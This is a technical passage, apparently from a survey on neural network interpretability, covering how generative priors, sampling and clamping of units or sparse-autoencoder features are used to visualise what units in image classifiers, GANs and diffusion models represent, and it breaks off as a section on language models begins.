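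These models are built around category labels, but the same formula would work for a hidden unit. We could use the trained p(x) as the reference and sample from exp(f(x)) p(x), where f is the unit's score. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) notes that a JEM's sampler can start from any image and tends to move it towards more probable ones. Adding the gradient of f at each step would also push the image towards what activates the unit. The samples would probably look more natural, but they would again reflect correlations in the training data.

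### A convolutional network with built-in sampling

Sharir, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Tensorial Mixture Models*, designed a convolutional network to be a generative model. Its hidden variables form a tree. Each position in a layer has one variable, whose possible values correspond to the layer's filters. The variable's value determines the probabilities for the variables directly below it, and so on down to patches of two by two pixels. To sample images for a filter, we set a variable in the filter's layer to that filter's value and draw the variables below it, one layer at a time.

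Sampling takes a single downward pass, so there is no Markov chain that could mix slowly. Once we fix a variable, the part of the image below it is independent of everything outside its branch of the tree. Correlated units elsewhere in the network therefore can't add anything to the sample, which still comes from a trained model instead of noise. Sharir and colleagues drew such samples from a network trained on MNIST and got small strokes from the third layer and complete digits from the fifth. The method requires non-overlapping patches and a tree structure, so we can't apply it to an existing classifier such as AlexNet.

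## What does a learned model of images add to the sampling?

A learned model of images makes the samples for a classifier's unit recognisable and varied, but it also fills in detail that the unit may not need. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues, 2016) combined such a model with a classifier to sample images. Its reference distribution was a prior learned from photographs, whereas Dai and colleagues had used noise. For a hidden unit that detects faces, the method generated human faces, dog faces and houses whose windows looked like eyes. Nguyen and colleagues judged these images by eye and did not measure how much of each was due to the unit.

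### An update with three terms

The images we want for a class y follow

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)

where the prior p(x) is high for plausible images and the classifier supplies p(y | x). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the normalising constant drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the image:

∂log p(x | y)/∂x = ∂log p(x)/∂x + ∂log p(y | x)/∂x

Langevin dynamics needs only this gradient. Nguyen and colleagues left out the accept-or-reject test and gave each part of the step its own multiplier:

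x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y | x)/∂x + ε₃z

The first term moves the image towards a plausible photograph of anything. The second moves it towards an image that the classifier assigns to y with more confidence. In the third, z is fresh Gaussian noise, which lets the chain reach different images. The prior and the classifier enter as separate terms, so we can swap in another classifier without retraining the prior, which is what "plug and play" refers to.

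The second term uses the log-probability of the class instead of its raw score, so a change that raises all the scores equally, like the brightness in the earlier example, doesn't affect the term.

For exact sampling, ε₁ and ε₂ would both have to equal ε₃²/2 and the steps would have to be very small. Nguyen and colleagues set the multipliers separately because this gave better images. With small steps, unequal multipliers lead to a distribution proportional to

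p(x)^(2ε₁/ε₃²) × p(y | x)^(2ε₂/ε₃²)

In their first variant, the reported settings correspond to exponents of 2 for the prior and about 305 for the classifier. If two images are equally plausible and the classifier gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.90, the first becomes more than a trillion times as likely as the second. In an exact sampler it would be 1.1 times as likely. These chains therefore strongly favour images to which the classifier gives a probability very close to 1, and how often a pattern appears in them is a poor guide to how common it is under p(x | y).

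### Earlier methods as special cases

If we set (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (0, 1, 0), we get activation maximisation without a prior, which in large networks tends to produce "fooling" images like the bell pepper made of fine noise. With (λ, 1, 0) and a Gaussian prior centred on zero, each step also shrinks the image slightly:

x ← (1 − λ)x + ∂log p(y | x)/∂x

Other researchers blurred the image between steps, shifted it at random, or penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. None of these methods adds noise, so repeated searches differ only in where they start and tend to end at the same few images.

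Simple priors of this kind are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) visualises a feature by maximising its activation minus penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) fixes how much of each spatial frequency the image contains and changes only how the frequencies line up. This controls the balance of fine and coarse detail but doesn't require the image to contain anything recognisable.

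### A denoiser as the prior

To use a richer prior, we need the gradient of log p(x) for photographs, and nobody can write down p(x). A denoising autoencoder R, trained on photographs with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, provides an approximation. If σ is small and the network is good enough,

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

The best guess at the original is an average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is. The correction R(x) − x therefore points towards more probable images.

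We can check this with a single pixel that follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. If σ is 1 and the noisy value is 10, the best guess at the original is 10 × 100/101, or 9.90. The correction is −0.099, close to the exact gradient of log p at 10, which is −0.1. With larger σ, the correction corresponds to a more blurred version of the distribution.

### From pixels to codes

The first variant, PPGN-x, applied a denoiser directly to the pixels. The images became blurry as the chain ran, and they changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. A chain that makes small changes to pixels has to pass through mixtures that look like neither image to get from a close-up of one flower to a field of flowers. A chain in an RBM trained on 0s and 1s gets stuck for a similar reason.

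Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran the chain on a code instead. The code h consists of 4,096 activations from AlexNet's first fully connected layer, just above the five convolutional ones, whereas a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has about 155,000 values. They trained a generator network G to reconstruct photographs from their codes, and penalised it when a second network could tell its images from real ones. As a result, G turns a wide range of codes into realistic images. The update becomes

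h ← h + ε₁(R(h) − h) + ε₂ ∂log p(y | G(h))/∂h + ε₃z

where R is now a denoiser for codes and ε₁ absorbs the σ². To compute the second term, a program generates the image G(h), passes it to the classifier, and works backwards through both networks to find how each number in the code affects the result.

PPGN's predecessor, DGN-AM (Deep Generator Network-based Activation Maximization), came from some of the same researchers shortly before and also searched over codes. It used no noise and no learned prior on the code, only a slight pull towards zero. Its images were realistic but mostly repeated one composition. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every result was a close-up against a green background, with small changes in angle or number of flowers. The results resembled the nine training images that activate the class most, but randomly chosen photographs of cardoons vary much more.

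Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM with four versions of PPGN:

| Version | What the chain changes | Prior on what it changes | Mixing | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Pixels | Denoiser for images | Very slow | Become blurry |
| DGN-AM | Code | Pull towards zero | Same image after many steps | Realistic, one composition |
| PPGN-h | Code | Separate denoiser for codes | Faster than PPGN-x | Similar to DGN-AM |
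| Joint PPGN-h | Code | Generator and encoder, trained with noise | Fastest | Better and more varied |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Code | Generator and encoder, trained without noise | Slightly slower than Joint PPGN-h | Best quality |

The two joint versions need no separate denoiser. They turn the code into an image with G, then pass the image through AlexNet to get a code back. This round trip serves as R. It probably works better because the code has to correspond to an actual image in between.

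The comparison between DGN-AM and the noiseless version is the most informative, because according to Nguyen and colleagues they differ only in the learned prior on the code. Adding that prior made the chain mix much faster. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the prior's strength, ε₁, for the class "planetarium". Without the prior, the chain did not move to a different image. With a small ε₁ it moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large ε₁ the prior overrode the class and the chain moved among generic images.

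The "noiseless" chain adds noise during sampling with a standard deviation of only 10⁻¹⁷. The numbers in a code average about 10, so ordinary computer arithmetic would round such a small change away in most of them. The variety must therefore come almost entirely from the starting codes and from the first two terms, which keep changing the code. Nguyen and colleagues say that proper sampling needs some noise, but that this tiny amount gave better and more varied images. So their best method is closer to a search that doesn't settle than to a sampler.

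They also tested the class images with a separate classifier, Google's Inception network, which recognised the intended class in 59.6% of the generated images, compared with 76.1% of real ones. The generated images were less varied than real ones. Similarity between images of the same class averaged 0.23 for generated images and 0.10 for real ones.

### What activates unit 196

To visualise a hidden unit, we replace the class in the second term with the unit. Nguyen and colleagues did this for unit 196 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, a unit that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector. They ran 10 chains of 200 steps each, which gave 2,000 images. They applied a softmax, the formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, to all the units at the same position in the layer, and kept the images in which unit 196 had a value of at least 0.97, meaning it was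 far more active than the others. They picked 400 of these at random and arranged them by similarity.

The images included human faces from various angles, with and without hats, as well as dog faces and masks. Some barely resembled faces, such as houses with eye-like windows and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. Earlier work had identified another unit in the layer, number 243, as a text detector, and it also gave a varied set of images.

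Multifaceted feature visualisation means generating the whole range of inputs that activate a unit. A single optimised image of unit 196 would probably have shown a human or a dog face, making the unit look like a narrower detector. The houses are particularly useful because few people would think of testing a face detector on them, and they suggest where the network might make mistakes. The older multifaceted method ran one search per group of training images and produced more variety than a single image, but at lower quality.

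However, the set is not a fair sample of what activates the unit. The softmax excludes images that activate another unit in the layer about equally, even if unit 196 is very active. The filter also removes weak responses, so we can't tell how the unit's activation falls off from faces to near-faces. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't report how many of the 400 images showed each kind of pattern, or whether other observers would have sorted them the same way.

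### How much of the detail comes from the prior?

The objection to a strong prior is that it adds details the unit doesn't require. Unit 196 might respond to two dark spots above a lighter patch, and the generator would turn this into a face with hair, a hat and a shirt, because photographs with that pattern usually contain them. A viewer could easily conclude from the samples that the unit detects all of these.

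The objection is correct for part of each image. At a single position, a unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer receives input from at most 163 by 163 pixels, about half the area of the image, and pixels outside that square can't affect it. If the sampler raises the unit's activation at only one position, everything outside that square comes from the prior, however closely it fits with the face.

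The usual reply is that without a prior, the search finds patterns that activate the unit but that nobody can recognise. Those patterns don't tell us how the unit responds to photographs. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, leaving the prior out also amounts to treating every possible image as equally likely, and nearly all possible images look like noise. The choice is therefore between priors, and we need a way to find out what each one has added.

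The obvious control is to run the same chains with ε₂ set to 0, from the same starting codes and for the same number of steps. Clamped samples from an RBM need the same kind of baseline. A second control could push the unit's activation down instead of up. If hats are equally common in all three sets of samples, the hats come from the prior.

As before, comparing with the baseline does not remove features that usually accompany the unit's pattern. For example, a face might appear in 30% of images from the prior alone and in 90% with the unit active, and a shirt in 20% and 60%. If shirts appear only with faces, two thirds of the faces have a shirt in both sets, so the increase in shirts is entirely due to the increase in faces. To confirm this, we could replace the shirt with background in each image and measure the unit's activation again. If the activation stays the same, the shirt does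 not affect it. Nguyen and colleagues reported neither test for unit 196.

### Diffusion models as priors

Newer methods use diffusion models as the prior. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images at many noise levels. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, so it extends the idea of the denoising autoencoder. In text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt guides every step.

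Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, objected that DGN-AM's images reflect the photographs used to train its generator more than the features the classifier uses. They searched for a prompt instead of a code. In their method, the prompt contains at least one adjustable word vector t, which need not correspond to any real word, and the search maximises

E_z[f(G(t, z))]

where f is the activation of the class or hidden unit and G(t, z) is the image that the diffusion model generates from prompt t and starting noise z. They drew fresh noise at every step, because otherwise the prompt would work only for one particular z. Once the search ends, new noise gives new images for the same prompt.

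For the class "bee" in CaffeNet, a classifier similar to AlexNet, DGN-AM generated bees, while the new method generated flowers without any bee. For "dog sled", the new method generated dogs, snow and trees. Pennisi and colleagues concluded that DGN-AM can hide such biases. The flower images suggest that flowers can be enough to activate "bee", but not that they activate it more strongly than bees do. A generator is also not strictly limited to showing its training data. Nguyen and colleagues' generator, trained on ImageNet, produced realistic alleys and hotel rooms when paired with a scene classifier, but it failed on captions that mentioned people or giraffes, which are not ImageNet categories.

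Pennisi and colleagues also visualised hidden units in a ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, for 90 ImageNet classes. One hundred computer science students rated how closely the generated images resembled highlighted parts of real photographs, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.08, compared with 2.40 for a method that optimises the image itself. But in the automatic analysis of these units, the search maximised the class as well as the unit, so those images show the combined effect of both. They also report that the search is unstable and that from some starting points it gets stuck and produces unclear images.

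*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the prompt to real words so that a person can read it. A language model fills in blanks in a sentence, and the search adjusts an extra input to that model until the resulting images activate the unit or class. The method takes about 10 minutes per class. It scored 0.94 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.89 for DiffExplainer, though this measure doesn't test whether the images describe the classifier correctly. In a study, 100 online participants more often chose DEXTER's images as matching the highlighted regions in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's as matching them in shape, texture or colour. We would expect this if real words convey objects and settings better than visual detail.

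*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticises both methods for losing information when a prompt has to describe the image. For instance, there may be no suitable words for the particular curve that a unit responds to. The paper proposes EnergyDPS, which it describes as lossless. Avoiding the prompt removes one source of error, but the diffusion model can still add details that the unit ignores.

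*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) removes the separate search for each image. Its model learns codes that are organised by activations, so changing a code directly produces an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. Zhao and Wang applied the model to artificial networks and, using brain scans, to regions of the human visual cortex. They report stronger control of activation and more realistic images than a recent method. Because the model learns which images occur with which activations, it could also learn patterns that merely accompany what the unit detects.

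### Comparisons that come close to the control

A comparison by Carnemolla and colleagues shows how much the prior can do by itself. For each of 30 ImageNet classes, they generated 100 images from a prompt containing only the class name and another 100 from DEXTER's prompt, then counted how many activated the class. For 15 of the classes, the classifier relies on the object itself, and the class name alone activated the class in 86.4% of images, compared with 87.9% for DEXTER's prompt, so the search added almost nothing. For the other 15, the classifier relies on things that often accompany the object, such as snow, and the class name activated the class in 43.1% of images, compared with 63.0% for DEXTER's prompt.

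The 20-point difference suggests that the search found something about the classifier that the class name does not convey. But results varied so much between classes that the difference is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent. A comparison within each class might be more conclusive. A hidden unit has no name to put in the prompt, so the baseline would have to be images from an empty or random prompt.

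They also tested whether a misleading start would bias the results, for example by putting "lion" in the initial prompt for "tiger". The search still recovered features of the right class, which shows that it can correct a poor starting point. But the test can't detect the influence of the diffusion model's own associations, because those were the same throughout.

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) had already used a design much closer to the control. They began with a real photograph, found the noise and prompt from which Stable Diffusion would reproduce it, and adjusted these inputs twice, once to raise a unit's activation and once to lower it. A penalty kept the main object nearly unchanged. For a unit linked to "fiddler crab", the sand behind the crab became more prominent in one version and disappeared in the other. The same happened with dry grass for a unit linked to "prairie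 chicken". The classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly with the unit's activation, even though the animal looked almost the same.

Features that the two versions share can't be due to the change in the unit, so comparing the versions rules out much more than a single image does. But if the diffusion model had added shells along with the sand, the shells would also differ between the versions, and we would still have to remove them and measure the unit again.

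Augustin and colleagues also generated images for four units that respond to different kinds of water. Each unit was highly active only for the images made for it. The diffusion model was the same for all four, so it can't by itself explain why each set of images activated a different unit.

They compared their edited photographs with images from a search with a weaker prior. The search's images activated the unit more, but contained mostly artificial patterns and usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the class. The edited photographs were more realistic and easier to interpret.

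## What happens when units inside an image generator are held at fixed values?

Holding units of an image generator at fixed values can remove an object from a picture or add one, often with little change to the rest. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) switched off sets of 20 units and made most of the people, curtains and windows disappear from generated conference rooms. When they switched on door units, doors appeared on buildings but not in the sky. Generating an image from the same random input with and without the clamp shows exactly what the clamp changed. But the layers after the clamp also respond to it, so some changes don't reflect what the clamped units represent.

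### Why a generator suits clamping

An image generator computes the pixels from its units, so we can hold a unit at a fixed value, let the later layers run as usual, and look at the image. To see what a unit in a classifier has learned, we need a search or a sampler that works back from the unit to the pixels.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator passes a list of random numbers through a series of layers to produce an image. During training, a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real.

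Each new list of random numbers gives an independent image, so there is no chain to get stuck. But training can lead to a similar problem called mode collapse, in which a generator produces the same output for different random inputs (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*). Clamped images from such a generator would all look alike, whatever the unit did.

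Bau and colleagues studied generators that each produce one type of scene, such as kitchens or churches. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), gives the dimensions. The generator turns 512 random numbers into a 256×256-pixel image through 15 convolutional layers. Layer 4, used in most of the experiments, has 512 units, each with an 8×8 map of activations, so one position in a map corresponds roughly to a 32×32-pixel block of the image.

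### Matching units to objects

With 512 units in a layer, it helps to know which ones to clamp. Bau and colleagues generated images and used a segmentation program, which labels every pixel with the object it belongs to. They enlarged each unit's activation map to the size of the image and marked the region where the activation exceeded a threshold. Then they measured how well this region matched each kind of object:

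IoU = (pixels in both the active region and the object) / (pixels in either)

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit is active on 3,000 pixels, tables cover 4,000, and the two overlap on 1,750, their combined area is 5,250 pixels and the IoU is 1,750/5,250, or 0.33. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables. The tables it matched differed in colour, material, shape and viewing angle, so the unit did not represent one fixed pattern of pixels.

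Few units in the first layer matched any object. Matches with objects were most common in the middle layers, and units in the last layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours. Often, many units matched the same object. In a generator of living-room images, 65 of the 512 units in layer 4 matched sofas.

To check the labels, people described the 20 images that activated each unit most. They agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units, and the program gave a confident label to 154 of these. Raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels. In one of the five failures, people had labelled a unit "sofa" from its top 20 images, but the program, which had examined 1,000 images, found that the unit was active mostly on ceilings. The images that activate a unit most can therefore be misleading about what it usually does.

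A match is still only a correlation. A unit could be active wherever there are trees without helping to produce them.

### Forcing units off and on

To test for an effect, Bau and colleagues chose a set of units U and a set of positions P. They ran the generator up to the layer under study, overwrote the activations of U at P, and let the remaining layers produce the image. Let f be those remaining layers and r the activations they left alone. Then

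x_off = f(0, r)

x_on = f(k, r)

The "on" value k for each unit was its average activation at positions where the object appears, weighted by how fully the object covers each position. The clamp therefore held the unit at a level it normally reaches when it takes part in producing the object.

The average causal effect of the units on object c is

δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

where s is 1 if the segmentation program finds the object at the position and 0 if it doesn't, and the average runs over many images and positions. To compare rare objects with common ones, the researchers divided by how often the object appears in untouched images. For example, suppose doors cover 1% of untouched images, 4% with the units on and 0.5% with them off. The effect is then (4 − 0.5)/1, or 3.5.

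GAN Dissection found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. Testing every set of 20 units out of 512 would take more than 10³⁵ tests, so it searched with gradients instead. It gave each unit u a number α between 0 and 1 that set how far to push it. For "off" it multiplied the activation by 1 − α, and for "on" it used αk + (1 − α)rᵤ, where k is the fixed "on" value and rᵤ is the unit's own activation. It adjusted the α values together to increase the causal effect, with a penalty on large values, and kept the 20 units with the highest α. The 2020 experiments instead used the 20 units with the highest IoU.

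### Removing trees and adding doors

In 2020, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church images. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and the images still looked realistic. The more tree units they switched off, the fewer and smaller the trees became. But nearly half the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute to trees.

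Some objects were much harder to remove than others. In the 2018 experiments on generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units for tables or chairs made those objects smaller and less dense but rarely eliminated them. Windows disappeared easily from conference rooms but not from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training image of that scene contains it. This would fit the results for chairs in conference rooms and windows in bedrooms, but they did not test it, for instance by training a generator on bedrooms without windows.

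Switching on 20 door units at a single position could add a door whose size, style and orientation matched the building, although the clamped values were the same each time. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or in the sky. The 2020 study repeated the test at every position in 10,000 images, with each unit held at a level it exceeds at only 1% of positions, and found the same pattern.

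A segmentation program might fail to recognise a door in such an odd place, which would make the result look stronger than it is. But the 2020 study printed one attempt to add a door to a tree, and the image shows no door, so the program's errors are probably not the main explanation.

None of these tests compares switching off tree units with switching off 20 random units. Bau and colleagues did include a random-unit control in another experiment, in which they switched off 20 units that were active on visible flaws in the images. This improved the images' FID from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for images made with the random units off.

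### Comparing the same image with and without the clamp

Clamping a unit in a generator is an intervention, rather than conditioning as in a DBN, because computation runs only from the random numbers to the image. The earlier layers and the other units in the same layer therefore keep the values they would have had without the clamp.

The random numbers also provide a better baseline, because we can run the generator twice on the same numbers, once with the clamp and once without. Every difference between the two images is then due to the clamp, which makes small effects much easier to detect. For example, suppose the share of an image covered by trees varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a clamp lowers it by 5 points on average. With 100 clamped images and 100 unrelated unclamped ones, the standard error of the estimated change is 2.8 points. If the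 change within matched pairs has a standard deviation of 5 points, 100 pairs reduce the standard error to 0.5 points. Reaching 0.5 with unrelated images would take 3,200 in each group.

But a change caused by clamping a unit doesn't always show what the unit represents. When the tree units were off, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator had computed details of the building that the trees then covered. So the two images can differ by a wall even though the tree units don't represent walls. Likewise, when the door units are on, the later layers determine the door's style from the building around it. We can say that these units make a door appear in suitable places, but not that they specify how it looks.

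We can also condition on a unit in a GAN by generating many images and keeping those that activate it strongly. Bau and colleagues did this in 2018 to find flawed units automatically. They generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, compared the 10,000 that activated it most with real photographs. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that people had picked by hand. As with clamped samples from a DBN, correlated units affect the result, so a unit could score badly because it is often active alongside the unit that causes the flaw. We can test for this by switching the unit off and checking whether the flaw remains.

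### Switching off units in a classifier

The 2020 study also switched off units in VGG-16, a classifier trained to recognise 365 types of scene. Switching off a unit can change the predicted label but not the image, so the experiment shows what the network uses the unit for without producing a picture of what the unit has learned.

For "ski resort", the four most important units in the last convolutional layer matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off these four lowered the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%, but accuracy over all the scene types hardly changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers kept only those 20 units and switched off the other 492, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%. The results were similar for the other scenes,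 so recognising each scene depends mainly on a few units in this layer.

In the generator, by contrast, switching off 20 units removed only about half of the trees. The two figures are not directly comparable, because units were chosen by their effect on accuracy in the classifier experiment and by how well their maps matched trees in the tree experiment.

### Clamping features instead of units in diffusion models

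Individual units are often a poor choice for clamping because one unit may take part in several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for more specific features by approximating a layer's activations h at one position as a sum,

h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

where the f's are vectors from a large learned dictionary and most of the coefficients s are zero. Researchers developed the method mainly for language models. To clamp a feature, we change its coefficient, which changes many units at once in fixed proportions.

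Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied SAEs to SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that needs only one to four denoising steps. The network has 11 blocks that combine the image with the prompt, and each adds an update to the activations passing through it. The researchers trained SAEs on the updates of the four blocks with the greatest influence on the image. Each update covers a grid of 16 by 16 positions, and each dictionary has 5,120 features. To turn a feature on, they added its vector to the update at chosen positions:

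new update = old update + A × f

The number A sets the strength at each position. This method raises the coefficient by a fixed amount instead of setting it to a fixed value, so it is not quite a clamp. The coefficient could have been replaced and the activations rebuilt from the sum. But the sum is only an approximation, so rebuilding would also have removed everything the SAE fails to capture and changed the image for reasons unrelated to the feature.

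The effects depended on which block the features were in. Features in one block changed the composition, such as which objects appeared. In another they added local details, and in a third they changed colour, texture and style. For example, a "tiger texture" feature added over a pirate's face gave the face tiger stripes. Interventions in the fourth block had only subtle effects.

Surkov and colleagues also tried to isolate single features by giving the model an empty prompt, removing all the other features in the block, and turning one feature on everywhere. For the composition block, the result often showed something related to the feature. They had used GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to describe each feature from the images that activate it. On CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a text, the isolated images scored 0.19 against these descriptions, compared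 with 0.21 for images that naturally activate the feature and 0.12 for random images. Since GPT-4o was not given the isolated images, its descriptions were fairly good predictions of what turning on the feature would do.

Even these images don't show the feature alone, because the other blocks still contribute. The baseline for comparison is the image that the empty prompt produced by itself with the same fixed random noise, which was something like a green and brown painting of nature.

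### Scoring the edits

To measure the effect of features more systematically, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same phrase with "pig" in place of "bunny". While generating the bunny, they added the features that were more active for the pig and subtracted those typical of the bunny. They did this for 296 pairs in nine categories of change, including object, pose, colour and background.

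The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each new image fitted the other prompt, and LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, to measure how far it had moved from the original. A good edit raises the CLIP score a lot while keeping the LPIPS distance small. By this standard, SAE features did better than individual units in every category except deleting an object, where the object often moved to another part of the image. They also did better than copying the complete activations, although that simple method was highly effective. As the researchers transferred more features, the results approached those of copying everything.

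The scores mostly concern groups of features, so we can't tell from them what any single feature does. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested single features in newer diffusion models built entirely from transformer blocks. To select a feature from a text description such as "red dress", they collected the image patches that activate each feature most and used SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, to find the feature whose patches best matched the text. Subtracting the description "dress" first helped to avoid features that respond to dresses of any colour.

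They then added the feature inside an outline of the dress at every denoising step, with the same prompt and noise as before:

new activation = old activation + ρ × R × f

Here f has length 1 and R is the typical length of an activation at that step, so setting ρ = 0.15 adds a vector 15% as long as a typical activation. On 1,000 test cases, using a single feature gave up to 86% of the improvement gained by using the activations of an actual target image.

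The 86% figure is probably a favourable estimate, because it comes from the best configuration and the researchers chose the best strength for each case after seeing the results. They also used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the images, so any error in how it recognises "red dress" could affect both steps. A different network or human raters would give a more independent test.

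### The timing of the clamp

An ordinary GAN computes each layer once per image. A diffusion model runs the same network at every denoising step, so we also have to decide when to hold the feature on. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which they ran for 50 steps. They divided the steps into early (the first 40%), middle (the next 40%) and final stages, and trained a separate SAE for each.

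In one test, researchers tried to confine an object to one quarter of the image. They added all the features associated with the object in that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. They did this for ten objects and all four quarters, and used a segmentation program to locate the object's centre in each resulting image. In another test, they added a single style feature, such as one for cartoons, across the whole image. They counted this as a success if the image's CLIP similarity to the style increased at all.

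| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Image closer to the style | Overall change from the style feature (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Placing the object at random would succeed 25% of the time, and by that standard the researchers could control its position only in the early stage. Style features worked best in the middle stage. In the early stage they changed the whole composition without giving it the intended style, and in the final stage they changed only fine texture.

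The success rates for style are less impressive than they look, because an edit that changed the similarity at random would still increase it in about half the images. The average increase was only 0.007 in the early stage and 0.006 in the final stage, compared with 0.021 in the middle stage. Tinaz and colleagues did not report how often an unrelated feature would count as a success.

The researchers also used different strengths at each stage when placing objects: 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage, which also has half as many steps. A higher strength in the middle stage might have moved more objects. Their other results still support the conclusion that the layout forms early. They could already predict roughly where objects would be from the features at the first step, and these predictions had almost stopped improving by the middle of the process.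 In one middle-stage example, adding "book" features to the top left turned a teacup there into a book but left the large book in the scene where it was.

Surkov and colleagues found that features trained on SDXL Turbo's one-step generation also worked when the model ran for four steps, and in SDXL, the slower model it derives from. In SDXL, holding a feature on from start to finish changed the image greatly, while starting later preserved more of the original. Style features took effect later than composition features, which agrees with the results from Stable Diffusion.

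### When the clamp has little effect

A unit may help to produce an object even if switching the unit off changes nothing. In the 2020 kitchen generator, one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, but some images had large windows while the unit was inactive. Other units can evidently produce windows without it, so clamping this unit at zero would not always remove a window.

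Later layers can also cancel a change. In 2018, Bau and colleagues switched on the same door units at many positions and measured how much the activations changed in each later layer. The change grew up to layer 12, but by the last layers it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not explain how the network suppresses doors in unsuitable places. What a unit contributes at one position therefore can't be generalised to others.

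In some networks, information can also bypass the clamp. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has skip connections, which carry activations from early blocks directly to late ones. Tinaz and colleagues suggest this is one reason they needed such large strengths.

Another is guidance. At each step, many diffusion models make one prediction with the prompt, c, and one without it, u, and combine them as

u + ω(c − u)

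If a feature shifts both predictions by the same amount d, the result shifts by d. If we add the feature only when computing c, the result shifts by ωd. If we also subtract it when computing u, the result shifts by about (2ω − 1)d. With ω at 7.5, these shifts are 1, 7.5 and about 14 times d. This fits what Surkov and colleagues saw in SDXL. When they added the tiger texture to both predictions, it was invisible even at twice the strength. Adding it to one prediction and subtracting it from the other worked best.

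Increasing the strength is the obvious remedy, but it can push the activations outside their normal range. The "on" values in the GAN experiments came from activations the units actually reach, but the strengths used to place objects in Stable Diffusion did not, and some of the middle-stage edits distorted the image. In an example from Xu and colleagues, raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 made the dress no closer to the description but nearly doubled the change to the rest of the image. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a related method that blends an SAE's reconstruction into the activations. For the model FLUX.1 Dev, the default blend is only 20%, to avoid garbled images. The procedure also compares the first few images with unmodified ones and stops if every pixel is identical, because that means the intervention had no effect.

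A feature can also be easy to interpret but have almost no effect on the image. In the SDXL Turbo block where interventions were subtle, one feature was active on the lower right of faces and another on necks and things worn around them. Both the activation maps and the most activating images showed this, but turning the features up or down barely changed the picture. Their activity shows where these parts of a person are, but we can't conclude that the features produce them.

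## How is clamping used to read units in language models?

To read a unit in a language model, researchers hold it at a chosen value while the model generates text, and look for what the texts have in common. In 2017, holding a single unit at one end of its range or the other made a network write favourable or unfavourable product reviews. In later models, researchers usually clamp SAE features instead of single units. They often can't predict what clamping a feature will do from the texts that activate it. A clamp strong enough to have a visible effect can also make the text incoherent.

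### Sampling one token at a time

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The program draws each token once and never revises it, so there is no Markov chain that has to settle, as there is in an RBM, and ten texts generated with a unit clamped are ten independent samples.

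To clamp a unit, the program usually overwrites its value at every token, including those of the prompt, and lets the rest of the model run normally. For the first new token, this is purely an intervention, as in an image generator. After that, other units also respond, because they process the text that the clamped model has already produced. For example, if the clamp leads to the word "bridge", every unit that detects bridges will be active at the next step. Such responses eventually bring an RBM's samples to the conditional distribution, but they don't do this in a language model, because it only adds text to the end. The prompt therefore stays the same, even if the clamped unit would almost never be active after it.

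### The sentiment unit

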